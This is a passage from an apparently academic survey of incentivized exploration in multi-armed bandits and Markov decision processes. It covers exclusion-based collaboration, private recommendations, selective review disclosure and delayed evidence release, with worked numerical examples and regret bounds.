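In *Ostracism and Forgiveness*, Ali and Miller (2016) show how serious this problem can be. In their model, people work together in pairs, and outsiders learn what happened in a pair only if one of the two tells them. As in CAOS, people can hide evidence but not fake it. Suppose Ann cheats Bob, and the rule is that everyone shuns a cheat forever. Once Ann is shunned, Bob has less to lose if Carol stops trusting him, so he does better by hiding what Ann did and cheating Carol while she still trusts him. Ali and Miller prove that permanent ostracism therefore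 never gives anyone more than they could get if only the victim punished each cheat. If the community eventually forgives, Bob can look forward to working with Ann again and has more reason to tell the truth.

CAOS avoids most of this because members show their choices to the whole group, so a member who plays the wrong option can't hide it. But its punishment is permanent and may fall on everyone. In the main text, the group excludes only the offender and carries on, but in the appendix's formal algorithm, any detected deviation makes all agents stop sharing permanently.

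This matters if agents make mistakes. Suppose each of ten agents accidentally fails to report once in a thousand rounds on average. Under the formal rule, the chance that the collaboration breaks down within fifty rounds is about 39 per cent. Shutting out only the agent at fault, and perhaps readmitting her later, would waste much less, but that rule would need its own proof.

### What the group gains

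Barnea and colleagues measure regret averaged over the prior. They prove that if the plan always gives every member the same option, no agent's regret under CAOS is higher than it would be if all $m$ agents obeyed the plan unconditionally. CAOS can do slightly better, because members leave when the plan becomes worse than searching alone.

The results apply to UCB and two other standard algorithms, Thompson sampling and successive elimination. Thompson sampling draws a set of averages at random from the agents' current beliefs and plays the option that would be best if the draw were true. Successive elimination spreads the agents evenly over the options and drops an option once the evidence shows another is better. In the table, $\Delta_a$ is the gap between option $a$ and the best option, and $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest such gap.

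| Group plan | What members play | Order of regret per agent under CAOS |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | All the same option | $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_a \frac{\log T}{m\Delta_a}\big]+K$ |
| Thompson sampling | All the same option | $\sqrt{KT/m}+K$, up to logarithmic factors |
| Successive elimination | Spread over the remaining options | $\mathbb{E}\big[\frac{K\log T}{m\Delta_{\min}}\big]$ |

For comparison, *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) gives a regret bound of order $\sqrt{KT\ln T}$ for an agent learning alone. With ten options and 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is about 316 for an agent alone and about 110 for an agent in a group of ten. *Collaborative Learning under Strategic Behavior* (Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which enforces exploration with fines instead of exclusion, notes that even altruistic agents cannot reduce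 regret by more than a factor of $\sqrt m$.

The UCB bound also has the same leading term as the bound in *Heterogeneous Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits on Stochastic Block Models* (2025), which is for agents who always cooperate over an unreliable network. Summed over the group, that term doesn't depend on the number of agents. *Distributed Multi-Agent Bandits Over Erdős-Rényi Random Networks* (2025) contains a matching lower bound, which implies that no reasonable algorithm can bring the group's total regret below the order of a single learner's regret.

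The first two rows include an extra $K$ because everyone plays the same option, so each agent has to try each bad option at least once, even in a group of a thousand. The summary at the start of the paper leaves this term out, but it matters in large groups. With Thompson sampling, it is larger than the other term once $m$ exceeds $T/K$, which is 1,000 agents in the example.

Successive elimination avoids the extra $K$, but the bound needs a small correction. The bound shrinks to zero as the group grows, while actual regret cannot, because in the first round nobody has any reports and some members get bad options. Adding a constant of at most 1 fixes this.

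Another problem with the gap-dependent bounds is that they average $1/\Delta$ over the prior. If two options have independent means uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, near-ties are common enough to make this average infinite, and the bound guarantees nothing. But an agent who confuses two nearly equal options loses only $\Delta$ a round at most. Accounting for this gives a bound of order $(\log T)^2/m$, plus the constants above, so collaborating still helps.

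### When one agent carries the cost

The guarantee for plans that treat members alike doesn't extend to plans that treat them unequally, as Barnea and colleagues show with an example. Suppose an agent on her own has regret $R$. A plan for $n$ agents picks one at random as the victim, who has regret $2R$, while each of the others has $2R/(n-1)$. The average is $4R/n$, so with ten agents each expects $0.4R$ before the draw, and all of them would agree to join.

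Once the victim learns she has been picked, she prefers to leave, since her regret on her own would be $R$. The plan then picks a new victim from the remaining nine, who also leaves, and so on. Everyone leaves before the first round ends, and each agent has regret $R$. A binding contract signed before the draw would keep the group together, but the threat of exclusion can't, because a member never gives up more than the other members' reports are worth to her.

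The diners face a milder version on the second evening. Suppose the best place they know is worth 0.75. A planner would have two diners try new restaurants. They would each give up 0.25, or 0.5 in total, and the group's total on the last evening would rise by about 0.57. But each explorer gains only 0.057 of that. The other diners can threaten to keep their results from her, but those results are worth far less than 0.25 to her, so she goes to the place she knows.

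Unequal plans can still work if each member's burden is small enough. If five diners explore on the first evening while the other five go to the known place, each explorer expects 2.18 over the three evenings, more than the 1.86 she would get alone. If only one explores, she expects exactly 1.86, and she leaves because CAOS keeps only those who strictly gain.

Barnea and colleagues prove a weaker bound for unequal plans in general. It treats an agent as if, in every round, she received the worst option assigned to anyone. Successive elimination does well by this standard because the remaining options get closer to the best one over time. After $t$ rounds, even the worst of them falls short of the best by at most a constant times $\sqrt{K\log T/(mt)}$.

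Their other example is a cruder plan that keeps each agent on one fixed option for a long trial period and then moves everyone to the best option. With ten options, ten agents and 10,000 rounds, the trial period lasts about 970 rounds. The regret bound under CAOS is of order $T^{2/3}K^{1/3}m^{-1/3}$. Barnea and colleagues take this as evidence that the protocol can sustain collaboration even under an unfair plan.

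The bound does not show this, because it holds whether or not the group stays together. A member leaves only if searching alone is at least as good as the bound requires. Again leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is lower than the $\sqrt{KT}$ that an agent can achieve alone only if $m$ exceeds $\sqrt{T/K}$, or about 32 agents in this example. In a smaller group, all the agents could leave at the start and still meet the bound.

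### What exclusion requires

Exclusion is a punishment only if the offender can't learn what the members know some other way. In CAOS, choices are private until a member reveals them. If outsiders can see them, leaving may be the best strategy. In a long game, an excluded agent who can watch a group that uses UCB would do better than the group's members, just as Jung and colleagues' free rider does better than the player he copies. The protocol therefore fits laboratories and software agents better than people choosing restaurants, since it is easy to see where others eat.

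The protocol also depends on proof that each agent tried the option assigned to her. Without it, she could exploit the best option she knows and make up a result. Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation*, describe the same problem in data pools that give data only to contributors. A contributor can submit a large invented dataset, receive the others' real data and discard the invented data. She can make the fake data plausible by collecting a few real samples and generating the rest from them.

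One proposed mechanism compares the agents' reports with each other. In the model, each agent wants to estimate the same average and pays a cost $c$ for every sample, which has variance $\sigma^2$. For each agent, the mechanism splits the other agents' data into two parts. She gets the first part unchanged, and the second with added noise that grows with the difference between her submission and the first part. If she invents data or collects too little, her submission is likely to differ more from the others' data, so she gets worse data back. Collecting enough and reporting it truthfully is then an equilibrium, and the group's total cost, counting both sampling and estimation errors, is at most twice the lowest possible.

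Ten agents working alone have a total cost of $20\sigma\sqrt c$. Pooling all their data would lower it to about $6.3\sigma\sqrt c$ if they were all honest, and the mechanism guarantees at most about $12.6\sigma\sqrt c$. *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (2025) extends rewards for truthful data beyond particular families of distributions, though in some cases the equilibria are only approximate.

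These mechanisms don't solve the bandit problem, in which agents also choose what to sample and their choices earn rewards. But they suggest an advantage of plans like UCB, which put everyone on the same option, so each report could be compared with $m-1$ others from the same round. Plans that spread agents across options learn more efficiently at the start but leave fewer reports to compare.

Step 1 also requires a lot of computation. For options that either succeed or fail, an agent's beliefs depend on the number of successes and failures of each option. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the number of possible belief states over $h$ trials of $n$ options grows like $h^{2n}$. With fifty trials, that is about 6 million states for two options and around $10^{34}$ for ten. A group makes more trials, so it has even more states.

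A well-known shortcut is to score each option separately, using its Gittins index, and always pick the one with the highest score. This is optimal when agents discount the future at a constant rate. But as *Approximation Algorithms for Bayesian Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2013) points out, it isn't optimal when the number of rounds is fixed, as in CAOS.

In practice, agents would have to approximate the values, and all in exactly the same way. If two members get slightly different values, one may leave while the other expects her to stay, which is a violation under the formal protocol. Members with different priors would have the same problem. Agents running identical software could avoid it, but hospitals would first have to agree on a common model.

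### When nobody can be shut out

Hu and Duan's platform can't exclude anyone, so far-sighted agents there withhold good finds until the last useful round. CAOS is easy to compute in their setting because the best observed reward sums up what a member knows. In the example with ten agents and 51 rounds, the planner's simple plan has everyone explore for three rounds and then use the best find. This plan treats all agents alike, so the guarantee applies and each agent would collect at least 47.95 under CAOS, compared with 47.7 under the best single sharing date and 44.4 on an open platform. CAOS would require agents to prove which options they tried as well as what they earned.

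CAOS also does this without hiding anything from members who keep to the plan. Its restriction on communication is mostly a threat, and if everyone complies, nobody in the group ever lacks information. A silent window, by contrast, hurts the agents every time, because they go without each other's findings while it lasts.

When results are public, players can punish a free rider only by no longer producing them. Hörner, Klein and Rady (2019), in *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games*, study players who see all of each other's choices and payoffs and can respond to a free rider by giving up on the risky option. If the free rider would then also give up, her pause ends all experimentation, so she chooses, as the planner does, between everyone experimenting and no one experimenting. They show that this achieves the planner's optimum when payoffs contain continuous noise, as in Bolton and Harris's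 model, and players can revise their choices often enough. Each result then changes beliefs only slightly, so the others are still willing to stop after a pause.

The threat fails when a single success proves that the risky option is good. After a success, everyone wants to use that option forever, so nobody would carry out the punishment. Exploration under open sharing then stops too early, as in the earlier example with two players.

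Exclusion still works there if players can hide their choices and prove their results. Suppose both have failed eight times, so they believe the option is good with probability 0.302. A player who tries again loses 0.396 on average this round, but the chance of a success is worth 0.516 to her because she would see the other player's result as well as her own. If she pauses, she learns nothing from the other player, and searching alone isn't worthwhile at that belief. Both therefore make a ninth trial, which is what the planner wants.

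## A central platform that holds back or delays what it knows

CAOS works because its members meet again and can shut out anyone who shirks. A tourist who eats one dinner in town and leaves doesn't care whether anybody will share results with her tomorrow, but a review site can still influence her because it knows more than she does. With silent windows, the platform uses this advantage by withholding its information from everyone for a while. Kremer, Mansour and Perry showed in 2014 that a platform can do better by giving each visitor private advice.

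### Advice worth following

In this model, agents arrive one at a time, choose between two options with fixed but unknown rewards, and leave. Each agent knows her place in the line and how likely each reward is, and she wants the highest reward for herself. The platform sees every choice and result.

*On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro, 2026) adapts the scheme to a small example. Option A pays an amount between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Option B pays 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. A pays 0.5 on average and B pays 0.4, so the first agent takes A. If the platform published her result, the second agent would try B only if A had paid less than 0.4. In the other 60 per cent of cases, everyone would take A forever, although B might be worth 1.

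Suppose instead that the platform withholds the result and sends the second agent to B if A's reward was 0.8 or less, and to A otherwise. If she is sent to B, she learns only that A's reward is between 0 and 0.8. Its average is then 0.4, the same as B's, so she has no reason to refuse. With a cut-off of 0.79, she would strictly prefer B.

The platform may recommend B to the third agent for two reasons. With probability 0.32, agent 2 has tried B and received a reward of 1, in which case B is better than A by 0.6 on average. With probability 0.2, A's reward was more than 0.8, so nobody has tried B yet and the platform is using her to test it. B is then worse than A by 0.5 on average. She can't tell which reason applies, but she follows the advice because her expected gain, 0.32 × 0.6, is larger than her expected loss, 0.2 × 0.5. From the fourth agent on, the platform has a record of both rewards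 and sends everyone to the better option.

| Arrangement | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Each later agent | Total for 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open sharing | 0.500 | 0.580 | 0.628 | 0.628 | 62.6 |
| Private recommendations | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.592 | 0.700 | 69.5 |
| Planner's optimum | 0.400 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 69.7 |

The planner starts with B, because if B pays 1 there is no need to try A, and if B pays nothing A cannot be worse. The platform cannot persuade the first agent to do this, since at that point it has no information that she lacks. This accounts for the whole difference between the last two rows, apart from the small losses of agents 2 and 3. The recommendations do better than open sharing once there are five agents.

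### One trial hidden among many recommendations

If rewards are noisy, one trial of B is not enough, and the platform has to keep sending agents there. *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis, 2015) does this by dividing the agents into phases. In each phase, the platform picks one agent at random and sends her to whichever option it wants to learn about. It sends the others to the option that looks best on the earlier data. An agent told to take B doesn't know whether she was the one picked at random, but she knows she probably wasn't.

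How short can a phase be? Let $d$ be the amount by which agents expect A to beat B at the outset, and let $G$ be B's expected advantage over A once the platform has looked at its data. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of agents are exploring, an agent will follow the advice to take B as long as

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}[\max(G,0)]\ \ge\ \varepsilon\, d.$$

The left side is what she gains when the data favour B, and the right side is what she loses when the platform uses her to explore.

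The averages are still 0.5 and 0.4, but A now either succeeds or fails each time, with every success rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. The first agent takes A. If she fails, which has probability one half, A's expected success rate drops to 1/3 and B is ahead by 0.067. So $\mathbb{E}[\max(G,0)]$ is 0.033, and since $d$ is 0.1, one agent in four can be exploring. After ten trials of A, two in five could be. More data only make the platform's advice more valuable, so the phases never need to grow longer.

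The exploring agents can carry out any bandit algorithm, one step per phase. With phases of five, the algorithm learns at a fifth of its usual speed, while four agents in five get the best option known so far. Mansour and colleagues also design a specific algorithm whose regret with $m$ options and $T$ agents is at most

$$c_{\mathcal P}+c_0\,\min\!\Big(\frac{m}{\Delta}\log T,\ \sqrt{mT\log T}\Big),$$

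where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two best options and $c_0$ is a fixed number. A planner's algorithm has the same bound without the first term. So the price of relying on persuasion is $c_{\mathcal P}$, which depends on what agents believe at the start but not on how many agents there are. The version that Kremer, Mansour and Perry proposed for noisy rewards has regret of order $T^{2/3}$, because it fixes its schedule of trials in advance and can't drop a bad option early.

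The constant $c_{\mathcal P}$ may be very large, however. Suppose agents believe that A's success rate lies between 0.38 and 0.62. Even if the platform knew the exact rate, B would look better only one time in twelve, and then by 0.01 on average, so only about one agent in 120 could be exploring. If agents were certain that A's rate was above 0.4, no result for A would make B look better, and nobody would follow advice to try B.

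Mansour and colleagues give another hopeless case, in which the difference between the options does not depend on how good A is. If B is a new branch of restaurant A and everyone expects it to be 0.1 worse, whatever A's quality, then no number of dinners at A can make B look attractive. For their main algorithm, they rule out such cases by assuming that the options' qualities are independent and that agents consider every quality possible.

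$c_{\mathcal P}$ can grow exponentially with the number of options. Strong initial beliefs also slow exploration. *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure* (Immorlica, Mao and colleagues, 2018) cites a result by Sellke and Slivkins for two options and agents whose initial beliefs are as firm as if they had already seen $M$ results. The time needed to get both options tried grows at least exponentially with $M$. This kind of advice therefore suits new products better than a choice between a familiar drug and a rival that doctors distrust.

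Mansour and colleagues nevertheless see clinical trials as a natural use, since trial organisers already withhold interim results to avoid biasing patients and doctors. Under their rule, a patient who follows the advice can expect to do at least as well as with the treatment she preferred beforehand, because she can always ignore the advice and take that treatment. She can still do worse than she would under open sharing, as the second agent in the table does.

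### Showing each person part of the record

People may not want to follow a bare recommendation from an algorithm they can't inspect. Immorlica and colleagues instead have the platform show each person a subset of real reviews. The platform decides whose reviews each person will see before anyone arrives, so it can't pick reviews to favor one option. Anyone who sees a person's review also sees everything that person saw, so readers can take the reviews at face value, without wondering what hidden information led earlier people to choose as they did.

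Agents in this model judge an option roughly by its average review. Suppose A succeeds with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.6. People rate an untried option at 0.5 and choose A when the two are level. Under open sharing, A's average eventually falls below 0.5, and someone tries B. With probability 0.4, B fails on that first trial. Its average is then zero, so everyone uses A forever.

The simplest remedy is to split the early arrivals into small groups, where each person sees only the reviews of earlier members of her group. In a group of five, the chance that somebody tries B is 0.625, so about 62 of every hundred groups will try it. Some of them will give up on B after an unlucky start, but others won't. Everyone who arrives later sees the reviews of all the groups, which together contain enough trials of both options to tell which is better.

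This two-level rule has regret of order $T^{2/3}$, again because the amount of exploration is fixed in advance. For a million agents, the formula gives about 24,000 groups. With five agents in each, 12 per cent of the million would choose with almost no information, even if B were so much better that a few dozen groups would be enough to show it.

Immorlica and colleagues improve on this by adding a middle level. They divide the groups into several batches and show each person in a new set the pooled reviews of one batch. If one option is much better, every batch shows it, and everyone in the new set chooses it. If the two are close, A comes out ahead in some batches by luck and B in others, so both get many more trials. The amount of exploring adjusts to the difficulty of the problem, even though the platform fixes in advance who will see what. With $L$ levels, regret grows as $T^{2^{L-1}/(2^L-1)}$,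 up to logarithmic factors. The exponent is 4/7 with three levels and approaches 1/2, the planner's rate, as $L$ grows.

| Arrangement | Growth of regret | For a million agents, without constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | $T^{2/3}$ | 10,000 |
| Three levels | $T^{4/7}$ | 2,700 |
| Four levels | $T^{8/15}$ | 1,600 |
| Planner, or hidden trials | $T^{1/2}$ | 1,000 |

These growth rates omit constants that matter a great deal. The proof for three levels uses about $1{,}000\log T$ batches, so the middle level would need more agents than there are in total unless $T$ exceeded $10^{21}$. Smaller numbers might well work in practice, but the paper's simulations cover only the first level. They suggest that small groups explore well if one or two reviews are enough to change people's minds, and that the number of agents needed rises quickly if it takes more reviews.

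The groups also have to be separate. If everyone can see what a few early celebrities chose, all groups may settle on the same option, leaving later readers with many reviews of that option and few of the other. Sharing tips among friends and family does less damage, as long as each circle is small and overlaps with only one group. A platform could tolerate that much sharing, whereas Hu and Duan assume none during their silent rounds.

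### When people can wait

In the models so far, agents must choose when they arrive, but someone considering a new vaccine can wait and see how others get on. Knoepfle and Salmi (2024), in *Dynamic Evidence Disclosure*, study a large population in which each person can adopt a new product once, at any time, and cannot undo the choice. The product is either good for everybody, with payoff $v_G>0$, or bad for everybody, with payoff $v_B<0$. The more people adopt, the sooner conclusive evidence turns up, good or bad. People differ only in the rate $r$ at which they discount later payoffs.

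If the platform publishes all evidence at once, people adopt gradually. Let $x$ be the current probability that the product is good, and let $b$ be the rate at which adoption would produce proof of a bad product if it were bad. The next person in line is indifferent between adopting now and waiting a moment longer when

$$r\,\big(x v_G+(1-x)v_B\big)=(1-x)\,b\,(-v_B).$$

The left side is what a person loses by waiting, and the right side is the value of possibly avoiding a mistake. With payoffs of 1 and −1, $x=0.7$ and a discount rate of 5 per cent a month, $b$ is 6.7 per cent a month. If people adopted any faster, the next person would rather wait for the evidence they produced. Good news doesn't appear in the equation because it wouldn't change the decision of a person who is ready to adopt.

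Knoepfle and Salmi prove that the best public rule is to publish bad news at once and hold back all good news until one fixed date. Holding back good news speeds up adoption because people have less reason to wait when nobody will get early confirmation, and because silence becomes reassuring when it rules out bad news but not good news. Faster adoption produces bad evidence sooner, which protects those who adopt later.

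The announcement date has to be late enough that early adopters don't wait for it. Suppose the last early adopter has the beliefs, payoffs and discount rate above. Adopting now is worth 0.4 to her on average. If the early adopters' experience would reveal a good product with probability 0.86, then waiting for the announcement is worth 0.7 × 0.86, or about 0.6, before discounting. She adopts now only if discounting over the delay reduces that 0.6 to 0.4 or less, which takes a little over eight months.

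Hiding bad news does not work in the same way. Knoepfle and Salmi prove that no rule can reveal more bad news by any date than prompt publication does. People wait because they hope to hear bad news before they adopt, which is the only time it helps them. If the platform promised to release more of it by some date than open sharing would have, people would wait for that date instead of producing the evidence.

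Compared with full transparency, this rule leaves the least patient people equally well off and makes the more patient ones better off. If everyone were equally patient, it would add nothing to welfare, because the first adopter's payoff doesn't depend on what the platform publishes later, and in equilibrium everyone else of the same type expects the same payoff.

A planner would have people adopt one after another without delay and stop as soon as bad evidence appeared, so the delays under the best public rule are a loss. In some cases the rule also leads more people to adopt without evidence than the planner would want, because an additional adopter makes continued silence more reassuring and so allows an earlier announcement. Knoepfle and Salmi note that private messages could achieve the planner's optimum. The platform would tell each person when to adopt and commit to sending her nothing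 afterwards, so she would have no reason to wait.

They compare their rule to clinical trials, which must report serious harm immediately but publish evidence of benefit only at a set end date.

### A warning that is never withdrawn

*Optimal Feedback Dynamics Against Free-Riding in Collective Experimentation* (Chen, Eraslan and colleagues, 2024) considers the same problem for people who differ in how much they want the product. It also lets the platform send any message, including a warning when the platform has seen nothing wrong.

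Their opening example has two periods and a vaccine that causes a loss of 1 to anyone who takes it if it is bad, and no loss if it is good. Suppose the chance that it is bad is 0.4. Half the people are keen and value the vaccine at 0.7, and the other half are cautious and value it at 0.3. Without further evidence, a keen person gains 0.3 on average by taking it, and a cautious person loses 0.1. Suppose also that if the vaccine is bad and all the keen people take it in the first period, proof that it is bad emerges with probability 0.63. If no proof emerges, the chance that the vaccine is bad falls to about 0.2, and a cautious person would gain about 0.1 on average by taking it.

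If the platform publishes everything, a keen person expects 0.376 from waiting while the others go first, compared with 0.3 from going first. The keen therefore all wait, nobody produces any evidence, and the cautious never take the vaccine. If the platform publishes nothing, the keen go first, but the cautious still don't take it. Welfare per person is 0.150 in both cases.

The best rule lies in between. If there is proof of harm, the platform advises against the vaccine. If there is none, it recommends the vaccine with probability 0.8 and advises against it otherwise. Waiting is now worth only 0.8 × 0.376, or about 0.3, to the keen, so they go first. The cautious then take the vaccine if the platform recommends it. Welfare rises to 0.181, compared with 0.189 for a planner, so the rule recovers 80 per cent of what full transparency loses.

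The drawback is that, with probability 0.12, the platform raises a false alarm and permanently warns the cautious half away from a good vaccine.

Chen and colleagues prove that a rule of this form is optimal for any number of periods and any spread of valuations. Once the platform has advised against the product, it never recommends it again. A person deciding whether to wait cares about the chance of ever getting a go-ahead, so a later go-ahead gives her as much reason to wait as an earlier one. But an earlier one leaves more time for others to learn from the people who act on it, so the platform does better to move all its go-aheads forward. In this model, neither full disclosure nor complete silence is ever optimal, and the platform can never achieve the planner's optimum.

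The two papers reach different conclusions about false alarms. Knoepfle and Salmi find that false alarms would not help in their setting, and they attribute Chen and colleagues' result to its fixed deadline. Without a deadline, everyone who should adopt has time to do so even under transparency. A fixed deadline seems realistic for a vaccine in a pandemic but probably not for new software.

The two models can also imply opposite policies for good news. When proof that the product is good can arrive as well, the best policy in Chen and colleagues' model may be to publish it immediately, while in Knoepfle and Salmi's model it is always best to delay it if it could come out before the last group starts adopting. Delay helps in Knoepfle and Salmi's model because people differ in patience, whereas Chen and colleagues assume that nobody minds waiting. A health authority would need to know which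 difference matters more among its citizens, and neither model includes both.

### What the platform has to promise

All these rules require the platform to commit to a policy that it will later want to break. In the example with 100 agents choosing between A and B, a platform that cares about total welfare would like to send the second agent to B unless A's reward is above about 0.985, because 98 later agents would benefit from learning B's reward. But if she expects this, she can infer from the advice to take B only that A's reward is below 0.985. A's reward is then 0.49 on average, which is more than the 0.4 she expects from B, so she ignores the advice. The platform can influence her only if she believes that it will stick to the cut-off of 0.8.

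A platform that delays news must also be able to commit to the delay. Once the early adopters have adopted a good product, publishing the good news immediately would help everyone still waiting. But if people expect the platform to do this, the early adopters will wait too.

The rules differ in how much people must trust the platform. A person who follows a recommendation must either trust the platform's algorithm or check that the recommendation is in her interest. Under the rule of Immorlica and colleagues, she must believe only that the platform chose her reviews before it knew their content. Under the rule of Knoepfle and Salmi, she must believe that the platform releases bad news promptly, but it can't invent evidence. The rule of Chen and colleagues requires the most trust, since people must act on the platform's warnings even though it sometimes warns them for no reason.

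A company might not use this influence for its users' benefit. Slivkins argues that its goals will typically be close to theirs, but Mansour and colleagues point out that a shop could use the same method to learn about whatever it likes, such as which expensive products sell. Each recommendation would still be worth following given what the customer knows, but she would be exploring for the shop's benefit, not other customers'.

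Outside information is a more immediate threat. Chakarov and colleagues suppose that each agent has an even chance of seeing the full record of earlier choices and results. If the platform knows who has seen it, there is little harm, because it can give informed agents the advice they would choose for themselves and continue its scheme with the others. If it doesn't know, then once A has yielded more than 0.4, it cannot recommend B in a way that every agent will follow. If it gives only advice that everyone will follow, it never learns about B, and regret grows linearly.

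They show that the platform can still learn in this example if it sends messages without expecting people to obey them and works with whatever reasonable choices they make. In other examples where people have private outside information, no policy prevents linear regret. A traffic app has this difficulty when its users also listen to the radio.

### Visitors who come back

Returning visitors cause the same problem. If the first agent got 0.9 from A and comes back, the platform can't get her to try B by hiding that result, because she already knows it. The platform knows what she has seen, so it can leave the exploring to newcomers. A site with many new users a day can do this, but a hospital network with a fixed set of members eventually runs out of people who know less than it does.

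Returning visitors who plan ahead may also free-ride. According to Immorlica and colleagues, nobody has worked out the extension to long-lived agents who maximise their long-term reward, even for plain recommendations.

A platform may still have reason to hold back information when people return, even though they then have their own reasons to explore. As the first section explained, agents who see the full record and make only a few choices each can still give up on the better option for good. Banihashem and colleagues show that this can happen whether an agent cares about the sum of her rewards, only her best result, or only her worst. Someone who tries several prompts on an image generator and keeps one picture cares only about the best result, while a driver who wants to avoid even one crash cares only about the worst.

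Suppose, for example, that each visitor makes five choices. Their initial beliefs about B are as if they had seen two successes in five trials, an average of 0.4, and they rate A somewhat higher. B then fails seven times in a row. A new visitor would try B on her first choice only if successes could make it worth using for the rest of her stay. But even four successes in a row would raise her estimate to only 6/16, or 0.375, still below the initial 0.4. As long as A's record holds up, she never tries B, and the next visitor, who sees the same record of B, reasons the same way.

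If B really succeeds 60 per cent of the time, seven failures in a row happen about once in 600 cases, and in those cases nobody ever discovers the mistake. Longer stays make such a run less likely to end all trials of B, since a visitor with more choices left needs more bad evidence to give up on it. Banihashem and colleagues prove a lower bound on the chance of failure that shrinks exponentially with the length of stay, but they leave open how fast the true chance falls. For visitors who make dozens of choices, the loss may therefore be too small to justify hiding anything from them.

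## When choices change the situation: exploration in Markov decision processes

A diner can choose any restaurant tonight, wherever she ate yesterday, but each turn a driver makes or treatment a patient receives limits what they can try next. To learn about an option that is available only in some situations, someone first has to reach one of those situations.

### Two uses of the same model

Hu and Duan use an MDP to model an agent's knowledge, with her best observed reward as the state. She knows from the start how that state can change, and she can try any option in any round.

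In the harder problem, a Markov decision process, the state is where the agent is in the world. Agents don't know at first where actions lead or what rewards they give, so they have to learn both.

An example world has three states, called Town, Pass and Valley. Each visitor starts in Town and has ten steps. Staying in Town gives a reward of 0.6 per step. One track leads from Town to the Pass and another from the Pass to the Valley, and walking either track gives no reward. The Valley's reward is either 0.9 or 0.1 per step, with equal probability, and nobody has ever been there.

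A visitor who stays in Town collects 6. If she heads straight for the Valley, she arrives with eight steps left and expects to collect 4. Even if she can turn back after one bad step, she expects only 5.15. Every visitor therefore stays in Town, and if the Valley pays 0.9, each collects 1.2 less than she could have.

When visitors skip a restaurant, they miss learning only about its quality, but when they skip a track, they also learn nothing about the places beyond it. A thousand visitors who stay in Town learn nothing about the Valley, and neither does a visitor who walks to the Pass and turns back. The problem gets worse as the route gets longer. If a traveller has to pass ten junctions with three roads each, and only one road at each junction leads on, there are 59,049 routes and only one reaches the end.

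A platform has more difficulty getting someone to explore such a world, because it can tell a diner to try restaurant B but can't direct anyone to a valley it doesn't know exists.

### Making familiar places look bad

*Exploration and Incentives in Reinforcement Learning* (Simchowitz and Slivkins, 2021) extends the private recommendations of the previous section to this problem. Each visitor comes once, for an episode of $H$ stages with $S$ states and $A$ actions, and all visitors start in the same state. Before the episode begins, the visitor chooses a *policy*, which fixes an action for every state and stage, and she sticks to it. She wants to maximize her own expected reward. The platform sees every past episode and decides what to tell her.

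Treating each policy as a restaurant and recommending policies at random moments, as in a bandit, can take impractically many rounds. With three states, two actions and ten stages, there are $2^{30}$ policies, or about a billion, and in some natural cases the known method for bandits with related options needs a number of rounds exponential in the number of options.

Simchowitz and Slivkins avoid this by having the platform discourage people from choosing places they already know about. Their algorithm, called *hidden hallucination*, again hides one randomly chosen explorer in each group of $n$ visitors. Every visitor sees a record of earlier explorers' trips. Ordinary visitors see the true rewards, while the current explorer sees the true map with low, invented rewards, so any place missing from the record looks better to her than the places in it.

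For example, suppose people do not know Town's reward per step at first. They think it is 0.6 with probability 0.8 and 0.1 with probability 0.2. The first group sees an empty record and stays in Town, which is worth 5 on average, compared with 4 for the Valley. Town's reward turns out to be 0.6. In the second group, ordinary visitors see this and also stay, but the explorer sees a record in which Town's reward is 0.1.

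She knows how the platform works, so she suspects that the record may be false. It would show 0.1 if she were the explorer, which has probability $1/n$, and also if she were an ordinary visitor and Town really paid 0.1. The probability she gives to Town really paying 0.1 is therefore

$$\frac{0.2}{\frac1n+\frac{n-1}{n}\times 0.2}=\frac{n}{n+4}.$$

With groups of three this is 3/7. Ten steps in Town are then worth about 3.86 to her, less than the 4 she expects from the Valley, so she goes. From the third group on, everyone knows the Valley's reward. If it is 0.9, a hundred visitors collect 714, compared with 600 under open sharing. If it is 0.1, they collect 594.8, because the explorer collects less in the Valley than she would have in Town.

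The platform can work out which policy a visitor would choose after seeing a false record and recommend that policy without showing her the record. She would draw the same conclusions from the recommendation and follow it.

The record leaves out ordinary visitors' trips because those visitors choose on the basis of true rewards, so their choices would reveal those rewards. If the explorer could see that earlier ordinary visitors had all stayed in Town, she would conclude that Town's reward was high and ignore the invented 0.1. Explorers' trips don't reveal true rewards, because their choices depend only on the map and on invented rewards.

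### What persuasion costs

For worlds without randomness, in which rewards are independent of each other and of the map, Simchowitz and Slivkins prove that every group's explorer visits at least one new combination of state, action and stage until all reachable combinations have been visited. Let $r_{\min}$ be the lowest average reward that people expect in advance from any combination. The platform invents rewards of at most $r_{\min}/(2H)$, so a policy that visits only familiar combinations seems to yield at most $r_{\min}/2$ over all $H$ stages, while one that reaches a new combination is worth at least $r_{\min}$.

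The explorer also has to find the invented record believable, which requires large groups. Let $C$ be the smallest probability, over all combinations, that a reward really is as low as $r_{\min}/2H$. In the worst case, all $SAH$ rewards have to look that low at once, which happens by chance with probability $C^{SAH}$. The group size that guarantees the result is

$$n=\left\lceil \frac{6H}{r_{\min}}\,C^{-SAH}\right\rceil,$$

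and the platform needs at most $SAH$ groups.

This number can be enormous. With three states, two actions, two stages and rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, there are 12 combinations and $C$ is 1/8. Each group then needs about 1.6 trillion visitors, and the whole search up to 20 trillion. If visitors did as they were told, 12 trips would be enough. Almost all the visitors are needed only to hide each explorer among people who are not exploring.

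The formula gives a worst-case guarantee. Groups of three were enough in the Town example because only one reward had to look bad, and it had a one-in-five chance of being bad. Simchowitz and Slivkins suggest their algorithm may be practical for small enough worlds, but leave open whether a number of episodes that grows only polynomially with $S$, $A$ and $H$ would be enough. That question is open even for bandits whose options have related rewards.

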